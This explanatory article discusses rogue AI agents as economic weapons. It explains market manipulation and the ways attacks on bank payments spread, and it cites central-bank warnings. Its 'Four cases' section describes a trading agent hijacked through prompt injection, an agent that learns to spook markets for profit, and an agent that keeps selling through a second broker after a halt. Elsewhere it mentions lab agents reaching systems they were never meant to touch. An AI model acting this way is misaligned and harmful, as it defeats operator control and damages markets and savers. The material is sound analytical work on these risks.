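# Rogue AI agents as economic weapons: deliberate attacks on markets and banks compared with accidental misbehaviour

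## AI agents, their operators and the meanings of "rogue"

The use of rogue AI agents as economic weapons is a scenario in which people deliberately set autonomous AI systems to manipulate markets, attack banks or profit from disorder, on a scale that harms a whole economy. No known campaign of this kind has succeeded, but its elements exist separately. Criminals attack banks with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Traders sometimes manipulate prices, and some savers and financial firms now let AI systems act for them with real money. Whether these elements could combine to cause an economic crisis is conjecture. Public discussion often mixes this scenario with the worry that AI systems might do similar damage without anyone intending it.

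### Agents, developers and operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or a trading account. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives a similar definition and adds that such systems learn from feedback and adapt to a changing environment.

Most current agents combine a large language model, which is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text, with a much simpler program that runs the model. The simpler program gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as fetching a page, running code or selling 200 shares. The simpler program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or someone intervenes. The cycle can run without a person,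 except at points where someone has chosen to require approval.

This way of working is recent. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in her speech *Agents of change* that AI systems produced content on request around the start of the decade, that from late 2024 developers trained them to reason through requests, and that agents now chain whole sequences of actions together.

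The developer is the organisation that trains the model and, usually, hosts it on its own computers. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent its task and gives it access. In finance these are mostly different parties. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed run internal workflows on models from outside suppliers. OpenAI supplied 76% of the firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%, and many firms used more than one. This splits knowledge and control between developer and operator. A bank knows what its agent is for but may know little about the model inside it. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, around half of the firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they use. The developer knows the model better and can cut off a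 customer's access, but it may not know which trades the customer considers normal.

Developers cannot always switch off their models. Some publish them for anyone to download, and they have no means of switching off a copy that someone runs on their own machines. Breeden says these open models are perhaps four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that users can breach the open models' safeguards. An organisation can also be both developer and operator, as when an AI laboratory tests its own model.

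A third party often controls the account. In late May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began to let customers connect their own agents to its app. According to the technology news site The Information, a connected agent can analyse all of a customer's holdings but can trade only in a dedicated account with a set amount of money, where no human has to approve each transaction. The customer is the operator, and the developer may be a company such as Anthropic. Robinhood is the third party, and it decides how much money the agent can reach.

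### How trades move prices, and how banks lose deposits

Suppose sellers on an exchange offer 1,000 shares of a company at $10.00, 1,000 at $10.10 and 1,000 at $10.20. Someone who buys all 3,000 at once pays $10.10 on average and pushes the price past $10.20, because no cheaper shares remain. A trade's price impact is the change in price that it causes. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far. If sellers had offered 100,000 shares at $10.00, the same purchase would not have moved the price. A share or bond becomes less liquid when nervous traders withdraw their offers, so an order that would barely move the price on a quiet day can move it sharply on a bad one.

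Short sellers profit when prices fall. A short seller borrows a share, sells it at, say, $100, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $80, the short seller keeps $20, less fees. If it has risen to $130, the short seller loses $30, and there is no upper limit to the possible loss. Short selling is legal in most markets and helps prices reflect what pessimists know, but it is also the simplest way to make money from damage that lowers them.

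Borrowing to invest, known as leverage, multiplies both gains and losses. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund loses half of its own money. Its lenders then ask for more collateral, and the fund may have to sell bonds. If several funds have borrowed to buy the same bonds, those sales lower the price further and force other funds to sell too, which is called a fire sale. The Bank of England attributes part of this danger to incentives, because each institution may ignore the combined effect of everyone's selling.

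A bank keeps a small part of its deposits as cash and lends most of the rest for years at a time, so even a sound bank could not repay all its depositors on the same day. Once enough depositors fear that the bank will fail, each has good reason to withdraw early, and the resulting bank run can cause the failure they feared.

### How much of finance runs on agents

The most widely quoted figure is that 52% of financial firms are actively adopting agentic AI. It comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 352 firms, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, and has been cited by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The figure includes the 29% of firms that are still in pilots, while the other 23% are at a more mature stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's own summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial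 services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting".

The sample may also be unrepresentative of the industry. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and the Centre warns that firms with an interest in AI were probably more likely to respond. Of the 352 firms, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the survey is weakest on the very large banks, whose failure would do the most harm. Few of the popular uses involve anything like trading. Across all kinds of AI, the firms most often named process automation, data visualisation and software engineering.

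The evidence on trading itself comes from officials, whose statements all suggest that autonomous AI is not yet widely used for it. In April 2025 the Bank of England wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production. In June 2026 Breeden described trading firms as using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that as far as he knew nobody was yet using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). These statements do not apply to older algorithmic trading, in which a program follows rules that people wrote. Such trading has long been common, and many of the firms that do it use established AI techniques to improve their predictions.

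Small investors may be moving faster than institutions. Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, The Information reported, and a figure of 150,000 has since circulated. In September the company launched its own "Robinhood Agents" inside the app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so even the higher figure would be about half of one percent of them. The number of accounts also doesn't show how much money they hold. If the average were $1,000 (an invented number), 150,000 accounts would hold $150 million, less than the value of the shares traded in a single large American company on an ordinary day.

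### Four cases

The ways AI agents could damage a market differ in who wanted the harm and who could stop it. These differences would matter if, for example, shares in Arden Bank, a fictional mid-sized lender, fell by a third in one afternoon.

In **deliberate misuse**, the operator wants the harm and the agent does what the operator intends. For example, a speculator sells Arden's shares short and sets an agent to drive the price down with sell orders and alarming posts. The speculator could stop the agent at any time but doesn't want to, so the broker, the exchange or the developer must do it. If the speculator runs a downloaded model, the developer can't stop it either.

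A **hijacked agent** has a well-meaning operator, but an outsider has manipulated it to serve their own ends. Suppose a pension fund's agent reads the news each morning and adjusts the fund's holdings. Someone who has sold Arden's shares short plants a passage on a web page, the model processes the passage as if it were an instruction, and the agent sells the fund's entire stake. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Bank of England lists it among the new risks of public-facing AI models, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The pension fund would want to stop its agent but might struggle to notice the problem in time.

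**Accidental misbehaviour** is harm that neither the developer, nor the operator, nor an outsider wanted. For example, a hedge fund tells its agent to earn as much as it can from bank shares. Through trial and error, the agent learns to sell in bursts that frighten other traders, then buy at the lower price. The fund didn't ask for this strategy, and its accounts show only a healthy profit. The Bank of England describes a similar possibility, in which trading models learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without the human manager intending this or even being aware of it.

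The severe form of accidental misbehaviour is loss of control, in which those responsible cannot direct or stop the system in time. For example, a hedge fund might notice its agent selling shares and order a halt, but the agent has also obtained access through a second broker and goes on selling there for forty minutes. Because a share price can collapse within minutes, even a temporary loss of control over a system that is not especially powerful can be expensive.

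**Collective harm** occurs when many agents act alike or affect one another, though each does what it was set to do. Suppose a thousand funds have each told an agent to sell bank shares after a loss of 5%. Bad news about Arden lowers the share price by 5%, the first agents sell, and their sales push the price down further until the next group reaches its limit. This is herding, in which many traders make the same move at the same time. No fund has done anything unusual, and switching off any single agent would change almost nothing. Only an exchange or a regulator can stop it, by halting trading for everyone.

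The trading records from these four afternoons might look much the same, with a wave of sell orders and a falling price. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the agents' instructions, logs of their actions, and a list of who stood to gain beforehand. Banks already face a small version of this problem. According to Infobae's account of Barr's speech, large banks report that AI agents are attempting transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot verify whether the agent is genuine or whether the customer consented. Such an agent might belong to a thief, or it might be the customer's own assistant, either hijacked or working properly. Barr named no banks and gave no number of incidents, so the scale of the problem is unclear. Some incidents will also fit two cases, as when a criminal's agent goes further than the criminal wanted.

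### Earlier classifications

Others classify the risks differently. The security company Trend Micro divides "rogue AI" into malicious systems, which attackers deploy themselves; subverted systems, which attackers take over from someone else; and accidental ones, which go wrong through human error or the limits of the technology. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann name channels through which AI could destabilise the financial system. These are malicious use, misinformed use and overreliance, misalignment (a system pursues something other than what its users meant), and a market structure in which many firms depend on the same few models.

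| Case | Who wants the harm | Closest term in Trend Micro | Closest channel in Danielsson and Uthemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | The operator | Malicious | Malicious use |
| Hijacked agent | An outsider | Subverted | Malicious use, in part |
| Accidental misbehaviour | Nobody | Accidental | Misalignment; misinformed use and overreliance |
| Collective harm | Nobody | None | Market structure |

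The last row is blank for Trend Micro because the company advises organisations on the security of their own systems. It looks for faults in a particular system, and in collective harm no single system has failed. Economists are used to crises in which every participant behaves sensibly, so this channel comes naturally to them. However, Danielsson and Uthemann have no separate place for the hijacked agent, which a security firm could hardly overlook. Their separate channel for overreliance covers accidents that begin with the person, in which an operator trusts a properly working agent with a task it was never fit for.

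### The dispute over the word

In finance, "rogue" traditionally describes a person. A rogue trader is an employee who takes unauthorised positions and hides them, as Nick Leeson did at Barings before the bank collapsed in 1995. Applied to AI, the word has at least two conflicting meanings. The malicious systems that Trend Micro describes are rogue to their victims, although they may obey their operators perfectly. In most other writing, a rogue agent is one that has stopped obeying, and the word suggests revolt.

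Some critics object to that suggestion. After the incidents of 2026, in which agents at AI laboratories reached outside systems that their developers had not meant them to touch, some observers saw rebellion. Others, including the computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, blamed lax security. On this reading, the important facts are what the agents had permission to do and what barriers were in place. An agent that optimises for a score will use any open route, and people had failed to close the routes to these systems.

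The objection seems right about the vocabulary. Neither accidental misbehaviour nor loss of control is defined in a way that requires a system to have a will, and talk of revolt can distract from the people who set the permissions. The objection has less bearing on the danger. An agent that leaves its test environment through a badly configured barrier has done something that neither its developer nor its operator wanted, and a bank harmed as a result would suffer the same loss under either description. The two readings do differ on the remedy. If lax security explains everything, ordinary security work, done properly, should be enough. If training also produces systems that search persistently for gaps, that work has to withstand much more active attempts to get past it, and the training may need to change as well.

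### Who has raised the economic worry

The most prominent warnings come from central banks, and each combines several of the four cases. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, touched on all four in April 2025. It discussed deliberate misuse under cyber threats, where it thought that AI could make attacks on financial firms larger and more sophisticated, help money launderers get around controls, and supply fraudsters with convincing fake voices and images. Its discussion of markets covered unintended manipulation and, above all, collective harm, since firms that rely on a few common models might take similar positions and sell together under stress.

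The Committee also described how AI could reduce risk. Better use of data might make firms less likely to be caught out by a price move, and more customised investment products might make portfolios less alike. AI also helps defenders detect attacks. The Committee noted that recent ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers had not affected financial stability, though they had shown how disruption at one firm can spread to others. This is some evidence that the system can absorb an attack on a few firms, but weaker evidence that it can absorb simultaneous attacks on many.

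By June 2026 Breeden had put deliberate misuse first. Her "most proximate" concern was the advance in agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which the British government's AI Security Institute had called a step change. She argued that the same tools help defenders, but uncover so many vulnerabilities that firms must repair their systems very quickly, and that attackers can study a published repair to work out the flaw behind it. She wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely. Trading agents came second in the speech. She worried that agents responding alike to the same trigger could cause harm collectively, and that accidental misbehaviour could make this worse if their objectives drift from the original goals.

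Barr's speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, in which he said he was speaking for himself, ranged more widely. His most distinctive point was that agents could cause harm collectively. Until now a customer has had to order each transfer, but an agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, Infobae reports him as saying, a bank run could develop within minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can step in. This could happen even if every agent was legitimate. Barr also cited research in which self-learning algorithms arrived at collusion or price manipulation that nobody had ordered, which is accidental misbehaviour. A Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA adds a warning about AI-enabled attackers "or even rogue AI agents" exploiting weaknesses in the financial system. That warning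 covers both deliberate misuse and, apparently, loss of control.

Official concern about AI includes the risk of a market crash that doesn't involve agents, so its level can overstate concern about agents. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, according to CNA. Their reasons included cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices. Barr spent part of his speech on the debts of the seven largest AI companies, which he expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

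These officials' warnings also largely leave out the case that matters most for the scenario, in which a person deliberately sets agents to trade a market into disorder. The officials mostly discuss malicious people in connection with hacking and fraud, and when they discuss manipulative trading in any detail, they mostly mean systems that learned it unprompted. Nobody at either central bank has described how a person who set out to disrupt a market would turn a falling price into damage to the economy.

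## What it would take to destabilise an economy

A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it damages an economy only if households and firms then find it harder to borrow, pay their bills or stay in work. To destabilise an economy rather than just cause a bad day on the market, an attack would have to cause losses that are large, reach many institutions and last a long time.

Most crimes against banks fall far short of destabilising an economy. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) describes how thieves in 2016 sent fraudulent messages over SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, and moved more than $100 million out of the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank. The theft hurt one institution, but payments elsewhere carried on. Even a firm's near-collapse can leave the wider economy stable, as when faulty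 software nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

A brief market shock lowers prices across hundreds of securities. The losses on paper may be enormous, but buyers return within minutes or hours. Hoaxes have caused small shocks of this sort. Lasting harm, by contrast, means that credit, payments, jobs or output suffer for months or years.

No agreed threshold separates these outcomes. The nearest thing to a public scale comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that ranks cyber incidents from one to five. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre grades each incident by its total cost and the number of people affected, which roughly match the measures of size and reach. Duration seems to count only insofar as a longer stoppage costs more.

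### Forced selling

Suppose a fund buys bonds worth 100 with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. If prices fall by 3%, the bonds are worth 97 and the fund still owes 90, so it has only 7 of its own money left. It can now hold at most 70 in bonds, so it must sell 27, more than a quarter of its holdings, and use the proceeds to repay debt. At this level of borrowing, every 1 the fund loses forces it to sell 9.

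A more cautious fund holds 100 worth of the same bonds, 13 of it bought with its own money. After the 3% fall, it has 97 in bonds and 10 of its own money, which is just within the limit, so it doesn't have to sell. But suppose the first fund's sale of 27 pushes the price down by another 1%. The cautious fund's bonds are now worth about 96 and its own money has shrunk to about 9, so the first fund's sale has forced it to sell nearly 6. The first fund has also lost another 0.7 on its remaining bonds and must sell 6.3 more.

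In this version the later sales are smaller than the first one, and the spiral probably dies out unless many other funds hold the same bonds. With the same funds but less liquid bonds, the sale of 27 might have lowered the price by 5%. The first fund alone would then have had to sell another 31.5, more than it sold the first time, and the spiral would have grown.

The market for American government bonds is one place where officials watch for this. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook reported that hedge funds held 10.3% of these bonds in early 2025, up from 4.6% four years earlier. Most of the positions are bets on small price differences, which the funds magnify with large short-term loans. If lenders demand more collateral or the price differences move the wrong way, the funds may have to sell quickly. When markets became volatile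 in April 2025, funds unwound one popular trade of this kind but kept others because short-term lending remained orderly.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Liquidity can disappear within minutes even when no lender is forcing anyone to sell. On 6 May 2010, investors were already selling American shares amid anxiety about Greek debt. The most heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index was the E-Mini, a future that lets traders bet on or insure against moves in the index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion.

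At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of America's two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs what followed. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The company sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

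Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the price of the E-Mini fell more than 5%. According to the official report's executive summary, waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic circuit breaker then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and afterwards the price steadied and began to rise.

Some individual shares fell further. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some firms left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price then went through at placeholder bids as low as one cent. By about 3:00 p.m. most securities had returned to sensible prices, and the main indices closed about 3% down on the day. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40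 p.m.

The crash was large and very widespread, but it lasted less than half an hour and did no visible damage to jobs or credit. Nobody had intended it. An attacker might be somewhat encouraged that many large funds could place an order of that size. However, traders had twice sold at least as many E-Minis in a single day during the previous twelve months without a comparable crash, so the thin market and nervous traders that afternoon probably mattered as much as the order itself.

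### Lost funding and lost deposits

A financial shock usually reaches the rest of the economy through lending. Cook traces one such path from the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 to unemployment in Michigan. Lehman's failure caused losses at a money market fund, a type of fund that savers treat almost like a bank account, and the fund could no longer repay the full dollar that investors expected for each share. Investors rushed to withdraw from such funds, which then stopped buying some kinds of short-term debt, including debt that car companies' finance arms sold to pay for customers' loans. With less credit available, car sales plummeted. Michigan's unemployment rate passed 14% in 2009, when the national rate peaked at 10%.

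The recession had begun before Lehman failed, and its failure was only one cause of those job losses. But the chain explains why a loss of funding can do more harm than a fall in share prices. When households cannot get car loans, they buy fewer cars and car factories need fewer workers, whatever happens to share prices.

Bank deposits are also funding, and depositors can withdraw it much faster than most lenders can. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* on the failure records that depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day and that managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. Together those sums equal about two-thirds of the bank's 2021 assets. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. According to Legal Dive, Barr,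 who led the Fed's review, said social media had let depositors spread their worries instantly and technology had let them withdraw at once.

The run soon spread. Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), from the New York Fed's research blog, uses payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs, meaning their net outflows were far outside their normal range. Five had runs on Friday 10 March and nineteen on the following Monday, with two banks in both groups. By Tuesday the unusual outflows had stopped. Only two banks failed in those days, but First Republic failed on 1 May. Its depositors had withdrawn more than $100 billion during the crisis, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*.

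The banks that suffered runs were weaker on average. They had less capital and held 3.7% of their assets in cash, against 6.6% at other banks. Uninsured deposits, which customers might lose if the bank failed, made up 49% of their deposits, against 39%. But the two groups overlapped a great deal, and the researchers could not explain part of the pattern. Someone who wanted to start a run could use published accounts to look for weak banks but could not be sure which of them would suffer one. A true announcement by Silicon Valley Bank itself set off its run, and the bank had badly managed its exposure to rising interest rates for years, so its case is weak evidence that a false rumour could bring down a sound bank.

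The runs also did not lead to the fire sales that economists usually fear. Almost all the surviving banks replaced the lost deposits by borrowing, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders to other banks. Three-quarters of the banks that suffered runs ended the week with more cash than before. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the fund that insures American deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific, but the episode as a whole falls between a brief shock and lasting harm.

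### An attack on a large bank's payments

Banks pay one another by moving reserves, which are their deposits at the central bank. In the United States, most large payments go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. It carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, and the five most active banks sent close to half of that. Banks depend on the payments they receive to make their own, so an attack that stops one large bank from sending payments could leave others short of reserves.

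In a "pre-mortem" of a hypothetical attack, Eisenbach and colleagues at the New York Fed estimated how short of reserves other banks would be if one of the five most active banks sent no payments. For each day of 2018, they took the actual payments, removed all those sent by one of these five banks, and recalculated how much each remaining bank would have held at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

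In this exercise, the attacked bank could still receive money because Fedwire credits its account automatically. It therefore accumulated reserves without passing any on. On average only 6% of the other institutions became impaired, but they included some very large ones and held 38% of the assets. The journal version of *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) put the share of assets at 31%. In the 2020 study, the shortfall averaged $122 billion on the first day and reached $1 trillion after five days, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

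An attacker need not start with a large bank. When researchers simulated silencing all the clients of one important technology supplier at the same time, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. On 9% of days, there was a group of small American banks that, if silenced together, would impair at least one of the largest. An attacker who knew the worst date for a particular large bank could also do considerably more damage than one who struck on a random date.

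If other banks notice the missing money, they may hold back their own payments as a precaution. Eisenbach and colleagues found that this barely changed the number of impaired banks but stopped many payments. They compare the forgone amount to about one day's American GDP in their introduction, but give a potential impact of more than 2.5 times daily GDP in their abstract. GDP in 2018 was a little over $20 trillion, or about $56 billion a day, so 2.5 days' worth is roughly $140 billion, or 5% of what Fedwire carried on an average day. A late payment does not in itself reduce output, but a firm that cannot pay its staff or suppliers may soon have to cut back.

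These results measure how exposed the system is to a successful attack, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The researchers assumed that a whole bank sends no payments for a full day and that neither the authorities nor, in the basic version, the other banks react. An impaired bank in the simulation is short of reserves but has not necessarily failed. The researchers had to choose the threshold for impairment themselves because nobody outside a bank knows how low it can safely let its reserves fall. Evidence from real events is limited. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) cites later research that confirmed the simulation's main dynamics in an actual cyberattack on an American financial service provider. It also notes that no cyberattack has yet had truly systemic consequences for the American financial system.

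### Loss of confidence

Fear can make each of these problems worse, because people act on what they think might be happening. If a rumour spreads that hackers have damaged an unnamed bank, depositors may withdraw money from several healthy banks. In the Flash Crash, some trading firms withdrew from the market because prices were falling in so many securities at once that they suspected a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

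A cyberattack can also slow a bank run. If the attack has frozen the bank's accounts, depositors gain nothing by rushing to withdraw. Eisenbach and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that it rules out a run, since a large bank has many lines of business and clients of the undamaged ones may still pull their money out. Other banks may not know whether the same attackers have reached them. In 2020 financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, so a bank could not quickly convince others that its systems were clean.

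### When computers stop outside the financial system

An attack could also harm an economy without targeting banks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and some banks had trouble. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The fault was accidental and not designed to resist repair, so the disruption from a deliberate attack that reached as many computers might last longer.

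The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was much narrower but took longer to recover from. The company shut down its systems after hackers broke in at the end of August 2025, and production stopped for about five weeks from 1 September. On 23 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the pause while the company worked out a timetable for a phased restart. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to the British economy at about £1.9 billion and counted some 5,000 affected businesses, many of them suppliers. It did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*.

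The Centre considers this the most expensive cyber event in British history, yet rated it only three out of five. The cost was less than 0.1% of Britain's annual output. The damage may have been limited partly because the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers, as teiss reported. It would be harder to do the same for fifty large companies at once. The Centre gave the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier that year a joint rating of only two, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. Several well-known companies can therefore suffer serious attacks in a single year without a national crisis.

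| Event | Size | Reach | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank theft, 2016 | Over $100 million moved | One account | A single theft | Profitable fraud |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Indices fell a further 5–6% | Most of the American share market | Under half an hour | Brief market shock |
| Bank runs, March 2023 | Over $40 billion withdrawn from one bank in a day | 22 banks | Two days of runs | Between a brief shock and lasting harm |
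| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | About $5.4 billion | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | Brief but wide disruption |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion | 5,000 businesses | Five weeks' stoppage, months to recover | Lasting harm to one industry |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | American unemployment of 10% | Much of the financial system | Years | Lasting harm to whole economies |

Only the crisis of 2008 did lasting harm to whole economies, and no attacker caused it. It grew out of bad loans and heavy borrowing that had built up over years. An attacker would have to find a system that was already fragile or do comparable damage to a sound one.

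### How much the authorities can repair

A sceptic could go further and argue that even a successful attack would have only brief effects. Prices recover once traders realise that the value of the companies has not changed. Central banks can lend to any sound bank that runs short of cash, and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices.

For a short crash with sound companies behind it, this is largely right. The SEC (2010) reported the day after the Flash Crash that the processes for completing trades had "functioned well and without incident", so buyers got their shares and sellers their money. But the repair was incomplete. The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that many others at badly depressed prices stood. Small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped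 too far could lose money permanently, and whoever bought from them could keep the gain. An attacker could therefore profit from a crash that did the economy no harm. Cancelling trades may also discourage buyers, since some trading firms told the regulators that they had considered the risk of cancellation when deciding whether to keep buying.

The argument is weaker for bank funding. A bank must pledge collateral before a central bank will lend to it. Barr told Congress that Fed staff worked with Silicon Valley Bank through the afternoon, evening and next morning to pledge "as much collateral as humanly possible", according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023). It was not enough. Banks that survived the same week show that emergency borrowing works when a bank can arrange it in time, but a faster run would leave less time.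 A loan also does not replace money that a bank has actually lost.

Interrupted payments and corrupted records pose a harder problem. If attackers stop a large bank from sending payments, the central bank can lend to those waiting for the money, but it cannot easily work out whom the attacked bank meant to pay. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank with doubtful records cannot send money and rely on cancelling mistakes afterwards. Eisenbach and colleagues think it would more likely stop paying while it rebuilt its records with its counterparties' help. If the corruption had gone unnoticed for months, the bank's backups might contain the same errors. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might need to go beyond routine central bank lending, either by declaring a bank holiday, in which banks close during the repairs, or by providing backup facilities in advance.

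A system under stress is also more vulnerable. When Eisenbach and colleagues repeated their simulation for 2020, an attack on one of the five largest banks had about 50% more impact in late February and early March, as the pandemic took hold, than in the rest of the year. Banks were sending more payments, and a larger share went through the biggest banks. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can wait for a panic. The simulation also gives some support to the sceptic, because the estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied large amounts of liquidity. The most dangerous time for an attack may therefore be the few days between the start of a panic and the central bank's response.

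## Manipulating prices through trading

Traders usually bear the cost of their own price impact, but manipulators try to shift it to others. Their success matters for an attack with AI agents because a profitable manipulation can go on for months, while one that loses money ends when the attacker's funds run out.

### Spoofing, pump and dump, and collusion

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Exchanges display waiting orders, and traders read them as signs of supply and demand. Suppose a share trades at about $10.00 and a spoofer places orders to sell 200,000 shares at $10.03. Some traders expect the price to fall and sell at $9.97. The spoofer buys from them, cancels the large orders before anyone accepts them, and sells once the price has recovered.

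In a pump and dump, the manipulator buys an asset, drives its price up, and sells to people buying because the price is rising. The traditional form relies on false claims about a company, but the manipulator's purchases alone can raise the price if enough other traders follow trends.

Collusion is cooperation between traders who would normally compete, so that all of them earn more at other people's expense. Shops can do this by keeping their prices high, and traders who have the same good information can do it by holding back their orders so that others can't infer the information from the price too soon.

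The best-known spoofer is Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Mini futures from his parents' house in west London. His customised software placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. American authorities charged him in 2015. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted illegal gains of $12.8 million. Prosecutors said his orders contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, though economists disagree about how much.

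Spoofing doesn't require AI. Sarao was one man with a fairly simple program, and he did it for years in one of the most liquid markets in the world. An AI agent might be able to find such tactics without anyone having designed them, and several experiments have tested roughly that.

### When a round trip pays for itself

A round trip is buying something and later selling all of it, or selling short and later buying everything back. In 2004 the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl defined price manipulation narrowly, as a round trip that a trader can expect to profit from purely because the trades themselves move the price. This definition doesn't require a false order or a false claim.

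*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a simple price model in which such a profit can exist. A trade of v units causes a lasting price change of θ·v^δ, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. θ sets the size of this impact and δ sets its shape. Doubling the size of a trade doubles the price change if impact is linear (δ = 1), but multiplies it by only 1.41 if impact follows the square root (δ = 0.5). The trader also pays an extra κ·v per unit, which doesn't affect later prices.

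Suppose κ is half of θ, and a trader buys 1 unit in each of four steps, then sells 2 units in each of two steps. The table shows how far the price has moved from its starting level just before each trade.

| Step | Trade | Price with linear impact | Price with square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Buy 1 | θ | θ |
| 3 | Buy 1 | 2θ | 2θ |
| 4 | Buy 1 | 3θ | 3θ |
| 5 | Sell 2 | 4θ | 4θ |
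| 6 | Sell 2 | 2θ | 2.59θ |
| Afterwards | None | 0 | 1.17θ |

With linear impact, the four purchases cost (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)θ = 6θ and the two sales bring in 8θ + 4θ = 12θ, a gain of 6θ. The trader also pays an extra cost of κ on each purchase and 4κ on each sale (2κ on each of 2 units), for a total of 12κ. When κ is half of θ, this equals 6θ, so the profit is zero. The same is true of every round trip, however the trader divides it up, because the trader in effect pays for half of each trade's impact.

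With square-root impact, the purchases cost the same, but the first sale of 2 units lowers the price by only 1.41θ, so the last 2 units sell at 2.59θ instead of 2θ. The gain is now 7.17θ, and the trader keeps 1.17θ after the extra cost of 12κ.

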